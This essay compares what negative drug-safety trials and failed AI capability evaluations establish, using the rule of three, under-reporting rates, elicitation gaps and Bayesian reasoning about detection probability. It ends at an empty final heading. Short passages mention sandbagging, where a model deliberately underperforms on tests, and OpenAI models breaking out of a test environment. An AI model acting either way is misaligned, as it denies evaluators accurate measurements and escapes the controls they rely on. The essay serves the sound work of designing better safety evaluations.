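# What a negative safety test means for drug side effects and for elicited AI capabilities

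## What does the comparison between drug side effects and AI capabilities claim?

Drug regulators and AI developers both rely on negative results when they decide whether a product is safe enough to release. A result is negative when testers look for a particular harm, or for the ability to cause one, and do not observe it. In medicine, the test is usually a clinical trial, in which patients take the drug and doctors monitor them. For an AI model, it is an evaluation, in which testers give the model a task and score how far it gets. A negative result may not be equally strong evidence of safety in both settings.

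In one invented case, 3,000 patients take a new drug in a trial and none of them has liver failure. In another, testers connect a language model to a simulated company network and instruct it to break in and reach a certain server. They run the exercise many times, and the model never reaches the server.

The trial doctors can say that nobody noticed liver failure in any of their 3,000 patients. The AI testers can say that this model, with these instructions, these tools and this much computing, did not complete the attack. The doctors would also like to say that the drug does not cause liver failure (or does so very rarely), and the testers that the model cannot carry out such an attack, but neither claim follows directly from the test. The reasons seem to differ. Any liver failure the drug caused would have happened whether or not a doctor was looking, whereas the model could complete the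 attack only if the testers found a way to get it to do so.

### Terms for drug harms

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Safety Data Management* (1995), which gives definitions agreed internationally by regulators and drug companies, recommends dropping the everyday phrase "side effect" because people had used it for both welcome and unwelcome effects. The broadest official term is *adverse event*, which means any harmful occurrence in a person who has taken a drug, whether or not the drug caused it. A trial patient who breaks a leg has had an adverse event. This broad definition lets a doctor record the event without first settling what caused it. When a causal link with the drug is at least a reasonable possibility, regulators call the event an *adverse drug reaction*.

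*Ascertainment* is how people notice and record harms that have occurred. One form is a monthly blood test that shows liver damage before the patient feels ill. Waiting for patients to complain is a much weaker form.

The word "spontaneous" causes confusion because it can describe either a harm or a report. A harm is spontaneous when nobody set out to provoke it, as when a patient takes a drug for its ordinary purpose and their liver fails. A *spontaneous report* is an unsolicited report of a suspected drug harm. The FDA's *E2D(R1) Postapproval Safety Data* (2026) defines it as a direct communication from a health professional or a consumer to a company, a regulator or a similar body, as long as the information did not come from an "organized data collection system". Clinical trials are such systems, so when a trial patient's liver fails and the trial doctor records it, the harm was spontaneous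 but the report was solicited. If a newspaper story leads hundreds of patients to write in, the FDA calls this "stimulated reporting" and still classes the reports as spontaneous.

The comparison with AI concerns how a harm arises. How the harm comes to be reported is a separate question of ascertainment, so a large database of spontaneous reports would not be evidence that drug harms occur without being provoked.

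### Terms for AI testing

A *dangerous capability* is something a model can be brought to do that could contribute to serious harm, such as carrying out a network attack. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reserves the term for skills that materially weaken a constraint on a credible route to harm, so being impressive is not enough. Whether a skill does this depends on the user, because a novice lacks much of what a state programme already has.

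A model's *propensity* is what it tends to do unprompted, as distinct from what it can be brought to do. A model that never volunteers attack code, but writes it well for a user who asks in the right way, has the capability without the propensity. CSIS points out that such a model may be dangerous while behaving exactly as its user intends. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, use "propensities" for the underlying sources of behaviour, the objectives and drives that a system might develop during training. Comparing models with drugs requires only the plainer sense, a tendency that shows in behaviour.

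*Elicitation* is what testers do to bring out what a trained model can do. A simple example is telling the model to plan its attack in stages before it types any commands. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists others: giving the model a command line or internet access, generating several answers and keeping the best, or having several copies of the model criticise one another's work.

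A *scaffold* is software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps. In the network exercise, it might be a program that passes the model's commands to a terminal, returns the output, saves notes and prompts it for the next command. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) uses "scaffolding" more broadly, as a collective name for the mechanisms that enhance a language model's capabilities, which include much of what other writers call elicitation.

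*Fine-tuning* is further training of a model on chosen examples or tasks, such as worked solutions to hacking exercises. Unlike a prompt or a scaffold, it changes the model itself.

The last of these terms is the *token budget*, the amount of text a model may read and produce in one attempt, which serves as a measure of computing effort. The text is counted in tokens, fragments that are often about the length of a short word. A model that runs out of budget halfway across the simulated network fails the test, but nobody knows what it would have done with twice as much.

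### From cause to recorded result

A harm or a capability has to pass through several steps before it appears in a table of results. The steps for the drug trial and the network exercise are roughly as follows.

- **Drug:** a patient takes the drug → the harm occurs → someone notices it → someone records it.
- **Model:** a tester finds a method that works → the model succeeds → someone, or some program, scores the success.

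If the drug destroys the liver of one patient in the trial, the trial's records may still show no injury. The patient may have dropped out and gone to a hospital that doesn't know about the trial, the doctor may blame a virus, or a clerk may enter the wrong code. After a drug goes on sale, many harms go unrecorded because doctors and patients do not report them. All of these failures come after the injury and do not prevent it. Evidence of the injury remains in the patient's body and perhaps in another hospital's files, where a more careful search could find it.

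Even if the model is able to complete the attack, the test may not show it. Some failures resemble the ones in the trial. For example, the model may reach the server by a route that the scoring program does not recognise, and a person who rereads the log can then correct the score. In other cases, the test never elicits the attack. The scaffold might cut off long outputs, so that the model loses the one line it needed, or no tester might think of letting it keep notes. The log is then complete, and the score correctly records a failure. Better ascertainment, such as rereading the log, may turn up hints, like an attempt that stopped one step short, but it cannot recover a success that never occurred.

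A trial can also miss a real danger by chance, because a drug may injure so few people that none of the 3,000 patients is harmed. So a missed harm means the drug chain failed after the event only if the harm occurred among the trial's patients. An AI test can also miss a danger by chance, because a model may succeed at an attack on only one run in many. More patients or more runs make such misses less likely, but more runs with a broken scaffold will mostly produce more failures.

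The two tests differ in what determines their *detection probability*, the chance that a test shows the harm or capability if it is there. In the drug trial, that chance depends on how many patients take the drug, how long they take it, and how well the doctors look for harm. In the network exercise, it also depends on whether the testers found a method that works. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what a test drew out of a model and what better elicitation would draw out. A model, unlike a liver, might also deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In that case, the model fails even when the testers use a method that should work.

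### The claim, and how far others have made it

The claim to test is that a drug's harms occur in exposed patients whether or not anyone looks for them, while many of a model's dangerous capabilities appear only when a tester elicits them. If so, a negative drug result should depend mainly on sample size and how well harms are detected, while a negative AI result should also depend on the testers' skill and resources. The contrast has exceptions, since some drug harms appear only under provocation and some AI dangers appear without elicitation, as when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026.

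Several authors support one half of this comparison or the other. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, observe that the adverse events drug regulators worry about are "often known and detectible". Their example is liver damage, for which medicine has an established set of measurements. With AI, they argue, a regulator might see every test and the tests might still miss undesirable behaviour. They attribute this mostly to AI harms being novel and hard to imagine in advance, which is a different point from saying that someone has to elicit them. Drug side effects are also harder to predict than their description may suggest. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) describes unexpected side effects, especially in under-tested populations, as nearly impossible to anticipate before release. That is a real limit on trials, but the contrast still holds, because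 a harm that nobody foresaw still happens to a patient, and somebody may then notice it.

On the AI side, Barnett and Thiergart argue that completing a task shows a model can do at least that much, but failing it is not by itself strong evidence that the model lacks the capability. The model might succeed with more training, a new scaffold or a new way of interacting with it. They add that testers have no principled method for telling whether they have elicited a capability as well as anyone could.

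Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues on statistical grounds that a measured harm rate depends on the model together with the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model (the assumed attacker and aim) and how the testers drew their sample. A change in any of the last four can change the rate even if the model stays the same. Kaur draws a comparison with drug trials. In early drug approvals, the absence of observed harm in small trials counted as evidence of safety. After disasters such as thalidomide, people in medicine learned to ask how much a trial of a given size and design could have detected. Kaur thinks AI testers should learn to ask the same about their tests.

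The contrast depends on whether testers can estimate how likely their methods were to bring out a capability that was there. If they can, elicitation is one more term in a calculation that drug statisticians would recognise, and the two fields differ only in degree. If they cannot, as the argument of Barnett and Thiergart suggests, the estimate needed to interpret a negative AI result is missing, and a larger test will not provide it. Drug harm rates also vary with the dose, the patients and the frequency of the blood tests, so they are not pure facts of nature.

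A more awkward objection is that the comparison pairs unlike things. A side effect is what a drug does in ordinary use, so its natural counterpart in a model is a propensity. The counterpart of a dangerous capability would be what a determined person could do with the drug, such as poison someone. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an essay by a physician who has worked on clinical trials, makes a related distinction between safety and security, and notes that drug development was never built to deal with people who would use a drug to harm others. Some of the contrast therefore comes from what each field has chosen to test for, and would shrink if the comparison covered only ordinary use. Some would remain in practice, because many AI safety tests look for dangerous capabilities.

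*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* points out that when a model succeeds after fine-tuning on a few well-chosen examples, it may be unclear whether the training revealed a capability or created one. If the training created it, the earlier negative result was correct about the model as it then stood. But attackers who can fine-tune the model themselves could still give it that capability.

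A more familiar limit on the drug analogy is that AI systems change, so a test result may go out of date. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) contrasts the stable chemical composition of a drug with AI systems that shift with software updates, retraining and new surroundings. Elicitation is a separate problem, which would remain even if the developer never changed the model, because somebody could still write a better scaffold for it later.

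The contrast raises two questions. The first is which statement about the drug or the model a negative result supports, and how strongly. The second is how much effort testers must make before the result deserves any weight. For AI, the second question has no answer until someone specifies whom the testers have to match. For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart say that testers must be better than attackers at finding what the model can do. The standard may be higher still for a model acting on its own, because it might use abilities that no human tester has brought out.

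## What does a drug trial with no cases of harm establish?

In the hypothetical trial of 3,000 patients, nobody had liver failure. This result limits how often the drug could plausibly cause liver failure, though it doesn't show that the drug never does. The limit can be calculated with a few lines of algebra.

Suppose that every patient who takes the drug has the same probability p of liver failure. A patient escapes with probability 1 − p. If one patient's fate has no bearing on another's, all n patients escape with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With 3,000 patients and a risk of 1 in 100, that probability is so tiny that nobody could believe the risk was really so high. With a risk of 1 in 100,000 it is 97%, so a trial without a single case is just what one would expect. Somewhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 lies a risk at which a trial of this size would have only a 5% chance of showing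 no cases. By convention, statisticians treat this as the highest risk still compatible with the result. To find it, they solve

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*. If 300 patients take a drug and none suffers the harm, the upper limit on the risk is about 1%. With 3,000 patients it falls to 0.1%, and with 30,000 to 0.01%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the rule for more than 30 patients, and note that even with 20 it gives 15%, close to the exact answer of 14%.

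Medical writers usually trace the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand's *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) also credits T. A. Louis, who wrote about the same problem in 1981, and retells one of the 1983 examples. Radiologists give patients a contrast agent before a scan, and the standard agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has such a reaction. The rule gives an upper limit of 3/167, or 1.8%, for the new agent's risk, which is twelve times the known risk of the old agent. The old agent would also cause no reactions in 167 patients about 78% of the time, so the clean record is hardly a reason to switch.

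Eypasch and colleagues wrote for surgeons. They took published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel, and calculated the upper limit on the risk for each series. The limits ranged from 4 to 120 in 1,000 operations, with larger series giving lower limits.

### How to read the limit

The 95% in a "95% upper limit" describes how the test performs, not the probability that the drug is safe. If the true risk were 1 in 1,000, about 95 of every 100 trials with 3,000 patients would include at least one case. A post on the BMJ's evidence-based medicine blog makes the same calculation for people planning a trial, and adds that researchers usually choose a trial's size to detect benefits, not harms. Even 3,000 patients may be too few, because researchers can easily mistake a single case of liver failure for chance.

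Even with a limit of 0.1%, as many as 1,000 people could have liver failure if a million take the drug. The true number could also be zero, and the trial cannot distinguish between the two.

The size of trial that researchers need depends on the risk they want to exclude. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the exact upper limit on the risk when none of n patients is harmed as 1 − α^(1/n), where α is the accepted chance of error (0.05 for a 95% limit). Their example is cisplatin, a cancer drug that permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients at a certain dose. If researchers test a treatment that might protect hearing, seven patients are enough to show with 90% confidence that the rate with the treatment is below 31%, provided all seven keep their hearing. To exclude a risk of 1 in a million with 95%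 confidence, they would need about three million patients.

Bayesian statisticians object that the rule ignores what people knew before the trial. Winkler and colleagues redo the calculation for the contrast agent, assuming that the new agent is probably about as risky as the old one, with a 95% chance that its risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, they estimate the risk at 0.022% and are 95% sure that it is below 0.11%, compared with the rule of three's limit of 1.8%. Both calculations use the same patients, so the gap comes entirely from the starting assumption. That assumption seems fair for a close relative of an old drug, but much less so for the first drug of its kind.

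They also show that a high estimate is not always the cautious one. One author's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. The rule of three puts the test's false-positive rate at no more than 3/13,000. With that figure, the chance that the baby had the disorder is 1.8%. With their own best estimate of the rate, 1 in 14,000, it is 5.3%. Choosing the higher error rate out of caution would therefore have made the disorder seem less likely. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also objects that the pessimism compounds when an analyst combines several such limits. So 3/n is a useful upper limit to report with a negative result, but a poor estimate of the risk itself.

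### What the rule takes for granted

The calculation depends on four assumptions, any of which can be false: the trial patients resemble the people who will later take the drug, doctors follow the trial patients for long enough, one patient's outcome does not depend on another's, and the results include every harm that occurs.

Many trials exclude the people a drug is most likely to harm (Loke, Price and Herxheimer, 2007, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*). If the liver trial excluded everyone with hepatitis, its 0.1% limit applies only to people with healthy livers. Volunteers may also be more health-conscious or more seriously ill than other patients (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*). Assigning them at random to drug or placebo makes the two groups similar to each other, but not to the general public.

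Some harms take years to develop. Aung, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, list bladder cancer from cyclophosphamide and lung scarring from amiodarone among the long-term effects of drugs. If a cancer takes ten years to appear, a three-month trial will not find it, even with ten times as many patients.

Repeated doses given to the same patient may not be independent tests. Suppose that 300 patients receive ten injections each and nobody has an allergic reaction. A patient who tolerates the first injection will probably tolerate the other nine, so the trial has tested 300 people, and the limit on the risk per person is 1%. Counting all 3,000 injections as independent tests would wrongly lower that limit to 0.1%.

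The last assumption fails whenever a harm occurs but is missing from the results. Hammad and colleagues give the example of a study in which doctors apply the criteria for liver damage inconsistently, so some real cases are not counted.

### Correcting for harms that nobody records

The formula needs only a small change to allow for missed cases. Let d be the probability that a harm, once it has occurred, gets into the results. Each patient then adds a recorded case with probability p × d instead of p. The equation becomes (1 − pd)ⁿ = 0.05, and the upper limit becomes

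p ≈ 3/(nd)

The table gives this limit for three sizes of trial, on the assumption that nobody recorded a case.

| Patients | All harms recorded (d = 1) | Half recorded (d = 0.5) | 6% recorded (d = 0.06) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2% | 17% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.17% |

When doctors miss cases of harm, the effect is the same as running a smaller trial. If they record half of the liver failures, a trial of 3,000 patients is equivalent to a trial of 1,500 in which they record every case. If they record 6%, it is equivalent to a trial of 180. A trial of 3,000 in which doctors record every case therefore sets a tighter upper limit on the rate of liver failure than a trial of 30,000 in which they record 6%.

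A company can make up for this loss if someone can estimate d. At d = 0.06, it could get back to a limit of 0.1% by recruiting 50,000 patients. It would usually be cheaper to keep its 3,000 patients and monitor them more closely, with regular blood tests or a nurse who telephones everyone each week.

The correction assumes that d is known and is the same for every case. If an analyst knows only that d lies between, say, 0.3 and 0.6, the cautious choice is 0.3. If doctors notice severe injuries more readily than mild ones, the limit for mild injuries is higher than the one calculated from the average d.

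Some harms, such as heart attacks, also happen to people who never take the drug. A large trial will have cases in both groups, so the rule of three does not apply, but missed cases can still distort the result. If doctors miss a quarter of the heart attacks in each group, the ratio between the groups stays the same, but the difference between them shrinks by a quarter and is easier to mistake for chance. Doctors may also miss a larger share of cases in one group than in the other. Hammad and colleagues describe how more testing in one group can find more cases there and make a drug look worse than it is.

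### How much goes unrecorded?

The best-known figure comes from Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*. They found 37 studies from 12 countries that estimated under-reporting. In these studies, researchers collected drug reactions intensively in a group of patients, then checked how many had reached the local, regional or national spontaneous reporting system. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, and the middle half of the studies fell between 82% and 98%. The median value of d is therefore 0.06, with the middle half between 0.02 and 0.18.

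Those values should not go straight into the formula for a clinical trial, because Hazell and Shakir measured reporting systems, which depend on busy doctors deciding to send in reports. Trial doctors see patients at set times and must record what they find. The last column of the table therefore shows what would happen if trial doctors recorded harms as rarely as doctors in ordinary practice report them. Hazell and Shakir also accepted studies of any design, so the median combines quite different methods and settings. The intensive searches must have missed some reactions too, so the true share that reaches the reporting systems may be even lower.

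The review suggests that doctors fail to report most serious reactions too. The median under-reporting rate was 85% in 19 studies of particular drugs and particular serious or severe reactions, and 95% in five hospital studies that looked separately at the more serious reactions.

Toxic epidermal necrolysis is an extreme test of side-effect reporting because it is hard to overlook. The skin blisters and peels away over much of the body, and many patients die. *Evaluation of the Extent of Under-Reporting of Serious Adverse Drug Reactions* gives its incidence as 0.4 to 1.3 cases per million people a year and describes drugs as its main cause. Aung and colleagues report that of 674 cases in Canada over six years, 4%, or about 27, were reported to the national monitoring programme. Doctors presumably treated the other patients for the disease too, but nobody reported those cases to the programme.

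A larger share of other serious reactions gets reported. In Australian studies that Aung and colleagues review, staff reported 43.7% of 222 episodes of anaphylaxis (a sudden, dangerous allergic reaction) caused by antimicrobial drugs, and 71.6% of severe skin reactions at a single centre. *Mining Patients' Narratives in Social Media for Pharmacovigilance* (Chen, Faviez and colleagues, 2018) cites an estimate that reports in the FDA's database cover 20–33% of the minimum number of serious events that researchers would expect. An analyst therefore needs a value of d for the particular harm and the place where people were supposed to report it, because no single value fits all reporting systems.

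Doctors' own explanations fit this variation. In one survey that Aung and colleagues cite, doctors' reasons for not reporting included that the reaction was already well known (75.6%), that it was too trivial (71.1%), and that they were unsure whether the drug had caused it (66.3%). Doctors said they were most likely to report a serious and unfamiliar reaction to a new drug. This is encouraging because regulators most want to hear about those reactions, but the Canadian figure is a reason to doubt that doctors act on their intentions. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) still describes under-reporting as a major limitation of voluntary systems.

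A direct comparison shows how low d can be for minor complaints. Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022) studied glaucoma eye drops in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*. Over five and a half years in 13 Latin American and Caribbean countries, their company received 75 spontaneous reports for 195 million daily doses sold. In Peru, it telephoned 246 patients three times over 60 days and found 94 reactions. Per dose, the company received about 1 spontaneous report for every 17,000 reactions found by telephone, or 0.006%.

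That number may be unreliable because the authors worked for the manufacturer, the telephone study was small, and nobody knows how many of the doses sold were used. All the reactions in the telephone study were mild, and four-fifths were eye irritation, which people rarely report to a drug company.

Still, the study illustrates the trade between n and d well. Taken at face value, the ratio implies that 195 million doses under spontaneous reporting were equivalent to about 12,000 doses under close questioning. The telephone study covered nearly 15,000 doses, so the two sources were about equally informative about reactions in general. The spontaneous reports were better at revealing unusual reactions. They covered more than 30 kinds of reaction, compared with 11 in the telephone study, and included two severe reactions. With so many users, even a very small chance of a report was enough to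 reveal rare problems that 246 patients were unlikely to have.

### Two questions, and the harms that only a test can show

When a report says that a drug "was safe" or that researchers saw no serious adverse effects, Loke and colleagues suggest asking how thorough the methods for detecting harm were, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long. The answers provide d, n and the length of follow-up, which are most of what a reader needs to put an upper limit on the risk of harm.

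A small study that finds no harm can be better evidence of safety than a larger one. Suppose one team follows 3,000 patients for six weeks and records whatever symptoms the patients choose to mention. Another follows 1,000 patients for a year and tests their blood every month. Neither finds any liver damage. The second study is probably better evidence that the drug doesn't harm the liver, because damage had more time to develop and the doctors had a reliable way to find it.

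A trial can measure benefits carefully but harms carelessly, so readers have to evaluate its data on harms separately. Loke and colleagues describe a trial that measures benefit with standard laboratory tests, while neither patients nor doctors know who received the drug. The same trial might collect data on harms through a questionnaire that only a few participants fill in, after they have learned which treatment they received. If a report doesn't mention harms, Loke and colleagues advise readers to assume that nobody looked for them or recorded them, rather than that none occurred.

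Blood tests matter because some harms cause no symptoms, like early liver damage that shows only as raised enzymes in the blood. Loke and colleagues separate such findings, for example low potassium, from symptoms that patients describe and conditions that a doctor diagnoses. A trial without blood tests has a d at or near zero for these harms, and as d approaches zero, the limit 3/(nd) grows until it no longer rules out any rate of harm. Adding one cheap test may be enough to fix this problem, which recruiting more patients cannot do.

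The premise that drug harms occur "whether or not anyone looks" therefore needs a qualification. A harm may occur without prompting, but detecting it can require someone to think of the right test and deliberately run it. The result also depends on the threshold researchers use. Some count potassium as low below 3.5 millimoles per litre and others below 3.0, so the same blood samples can yield different numbers of cases.

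Silent harms also make d harder to estimate. Hazell and Shakir's studies could measure under-reporting only because a more intensive search had found the missing reactions. If the intensive search would also miss a harm, researchers can't measure its under-reporting this way. They can sometimes check their instruments in advance, as when heart-rhythm studies include a drug with a known effect, but only if they already have a particular harm in mind.

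A blood test for liver damage detects enzyme levels that were already high when the nurse drew the blood. That makes it different from elicitation, though the two may look similar because both require a tester to do something skilled before anything shows.

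## What does a failed attempt to elicit a capability establish?

In each run of the network exercise, the model either reaches the server or fails, just as each patient in the liver trial either has liver failure or does not. Testers could therefore apply the rule of three to runs as they would to patients. The arithmetic would be correct, but the resulting limit on the success rate would hold only for the method they used, because a model's success rate depends on its prompt, scaffold and token budget, and on whether anyone has fine-tuned it for the task.

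Let e be the method and p(e) the model's success rate with it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses similar notation and defines the "elicitation probability" of a query as the chance that one sampled answer to it shows a particular behaviour. Many of the paper's queries had less than a 1% chance of producing the behaviour, and much of the risk in use often came from the queries with the highest chance. An average over queries can therefore hide a danger. An average over methods would be even less useful, because someone who wants to misuse the model will keep whichever method works best.

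If testers use a method e₁ and the model fails on all n runs, then by the rule of three its success rate with that method, p(e₁), is probably no higher than 3/n. For misuse, the number that matters is p(e*), the success rate with the best method a misuser could find and has the resources to use. The bound on p(e₁) does not by itself put a limit on p(e*).

In an invented example, testers give a model 200,000 tokens for each attempt on the simulated network and run the exercise 300 times. The model fails every time, so they report an upper limit of 1% on its success rate. A second team gives the same model two million tokens per attempt, and it reaches the server in 90 of 300 runs, or 30%.

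Both results can be right, because the first team measured the model on a small budget and the second on a large one. It would be a mistake to leave out the budget and report that "the model succeeds at most 1% of the time". *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do is really a claim about a testing configuration if it doesn't explain how the testers elicited the capability.

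### Why more runs do not help

Repeating the exercise can't reveal an attack that needs a larger token budget. Suppose the attack takes at least 500,000 tokens and the first team allows 200,000 per run. The success rate on that budget is then exactly zero, and even a million more runs would fail. Another 2,700 failed runs would lower the upper limit on the success rate tenfold, to 0.1%, but only for that budget.

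Studying more patients can make up for doctors failing to record some of a drug's harms, because each case has its own chance of being noticed. Repeating an AI test doesn't help in the same way, because any flaw in the method affects every run.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the testers think there is an even chance that their method works on this model, and that a working method would succeed on 30% of runs. If every run had its own separate even chance of working, the average success rate would be 15%, and the probability of 300 failures in a row would be 0.85³⁰⁰, which is practically zero. With one method for all the runs, the probability is

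0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7³⁰⁰

The second term is practically zero, but the first does not depend on the number of runs. The testers would have a 50% chance of seeing every run fail, whether they did 300 runs or 3,000.

Kaur applies a standard statistical correction for correlated observations to test prompts that share a template. The correction divides the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. If all 300 network runs form one group with the same correlation, the divisor is 30.9, and they carry about as much information as ten independent runs. If they always succeed or fail together, they carry only as much as one. Kaur warns that the correction is only an approximation, but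 it shows roughly how much correlation can reduce the effective number of runs.

When an expert adapts each prompt to the model's last answer, Kaur counts a campaign of a hundred prompts as one trial, because each attempt depends on those before it. A second trial has to start from the beginning, with a different tester or random seed and nothing carried over from the first.

A drug trial can also miss the same harm in every patient, as when a trial without blood tests does not detect early liver damage. But doctors usually know which test they left out, while the testers in the network exercise may not know that a better scaffold exists.

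### When can testers conclude that a capability is absent?

Even for a fixed method, many published tests may be too small to support the claims based on them. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) treats the question as a formal hypothesis test. Testers first choose a threshold p₀, the success rate at which the capability would become a concern. They then assume that the model's true rate is at least p₀, and conclude that it is below p₀ only if the model succeeds too rarely to fit that assumption. The test is one-sided because only a low success rate can support that conclusion.

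If every run fails, the calculation is the same as for the rule of three. For a threshold of 1% and a 5% chance of error, testers need 299 failures in a row. They can also allow an occasional success if they do more runs. With one success they need 473 runs in total, and with two, 628.

Testers should also ask about the test's power, which is the probability that it will clear a model whose true success rate is below the threshold. A model with a true rate of 0.5%, half the threshold, would produce no successes in 299 runs only 22% of the time, so most tests of such a model would be inconclusive. With a true rate of 0.1%, the chance of no successes rises to 74%.

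A test can also be so small that no result would support the claim. A model with a success rate exactly at the 1% threshold would fail 50 runs in a row about 60% of the time, so 50 failures cannot show that the rate is below 1%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tools to published data and report that several widely cited negative findings are underpowered at the thresholds that the accompanying policy claims imply.

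Testers can also save runs with a procedure based on the sequential probability ratio test. Instead of fixing the number of runs in advance, they check after each run whether the results so far fit better with a success rate at the threshold or with some lower, safer rate. Each failure is weak evidence for the safer rate, and each success is strong evidence for the threshold rate. Testers stop when the evidence crosses a limit they set beforehand. These limits account for repeated checking, so the procedure differs from repeating an ordinary test and stopping at a convenient moment. When the capability is absent, the procedure reportedly needs up to 40% fewer runs on average than a test with a fixed number of runs and the same guarantees.

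Testing many capabilities at once also raises the chance of wrongly clearing at least one. If a model is exactly at the threshold for ten capabilities and testers accept a 5% chance of error on each, that chance is about 40%, assuming the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error among the tests, so each gets 0.5%, and the number of consecutive failures needed to clear each capability at a 1% threshold rises from 299 to 528. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a version with the Simes correction, which ranks the results and is less strict with those further down the ranking.

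*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) warns that strict corrections such as Bonferroni can hide real risks in uplift studies, which measure how much an AI system improves people's ability to do something harmful. This appears to conflict with Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's advice only because the two start from different assumptions. An ordinary uplift study assumes that the AI makes no difference and looks for evidence against that, so a stricter standard makes danger harder to find. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi assume that the model is dangerous, so under their approach a stricter standard makes it harder to claim that the model is safe.

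For the same reason, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* objects to reports of "no significant difference", which a study can produce simply by having too few participants. It recommends choosing in advance the smallest effect that would be worrying and recruiting enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. Researchers who want to claim safety should run an equivalence test, which checks whether the data place the effect within limits that everyone agreed on beforehand.

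These methods stop testers from mistaking a short run of failures for a low success rate, but the rate they test is still p(e₁). In the invented example, the first team's 300 failures pass the test at a threshold of 1%, yet the model succeeds 30% of the time with two million tokens. A bigger sample or a better stopping rule would have led the team to the same conclusion.

### From failed runs to a probability

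To say anything about the best method, testers need an estimate of how likely they were to find a method that works. Let q be the probability, before the test, that the capability is present, meaning that some method within a misuser's reach would make the model succeed often enough to matter. Let s be the detection probability of the test as a whole. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that it is present after a negative result:

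q(1 − s) / (q(1 − s) + 1 − q)

If q is 0.3, 300 of 1,000 hypothetical models have the capability. A test with s = 0.9 detects it in 270 of them and misses it in 30. The 700 models without the capability also test negative, so 30 of the 730 negative results are wrong, and a model that tests negative still has about a 4% chance of having the capability. If s is only 0.4, the test misses 180 models, and the chance is about 20%.

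| Detection probability s | Prior q = 0.1 | Prior q = 0.3 | Prior q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 0.4 | 6% | 20% | 58% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 4% | 19% |

In the first row, the test could not have found anything, so a negative result does not change the probability that the model has the capability. A negative result deserves more suspicion when the model is highly capable, as the last column shows. If there was a 70% chance before testing that the model could carry out the attack, there is still about a one in five chance after a negative result on even a good test.

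The detection probability, s, is the chance that the testers' method works at all multiplied by the chance that a working method succeeds at least once in n runs. Extra runs raise only the second chance. Suppose the first is 0.4, and a working method succeeds on 1% of runs. With 300 runs, the second chance is 95%, so s is 0.38, and a negative result lowers the probability of the capability from 30% to 21%. With ten times as many runs, it would fall to just over 20%. With 300 runs and a better method, whose chance of working was 0.9, it would fall to about 6%.

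Several separate attempts can also help. Suppose five teams each have an independent 40% chance of finding a working method if the model has the capability. The probability that all five miss it is then 0.6⁵, or 8%, and if they all fail, the 30% prior falls to about 3%. Real teams are unlikely to be so independent. They read the same papers and often borrow the same scaffolds, so if one team overlooks a trick, the others may too.

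Kaur gives a more general formula that allows for false alarms, as when a scoring program mistakes a failed attack for a success. If q₁ is the chance that the procedure produces a harmful result from a dangerous model and q₀ the chance that it does so from an acceptable one, n independent negative results multiply the odds of danger by

[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ

With no false alarms and a single campaign, this reduces to the formula above, with q₁ in place of s. A failure is evidence only if the two chances differ. If a red team gets a harmful result from 90% of dangerous models and 90% of acceptable ones, its failure on a particular model provides no evidence, despite its high success rate. If the rates are 90% and 10%, one failed campaign provides about as much evidence as 4,400 fixed prompts that all fail to draw a harmful answer, when each would draw one from a dangerous model one time in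 a thousand and from an acceptable model half as often.

s is usually unknown. To measure it, testers would need to run their procedure on models that they know have the capability and record how often it finds it. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the rate. The number of failed runs does not determine s, so without that rate the answer may depend mostly on the analyst's optimism. With a prior of 30%, someone who thinks s is 0.9 would put the remaining chance of danger at 4%, while someone who thinks s is 0.2 would put it at 26%.

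### Do tests give only lower bounds?

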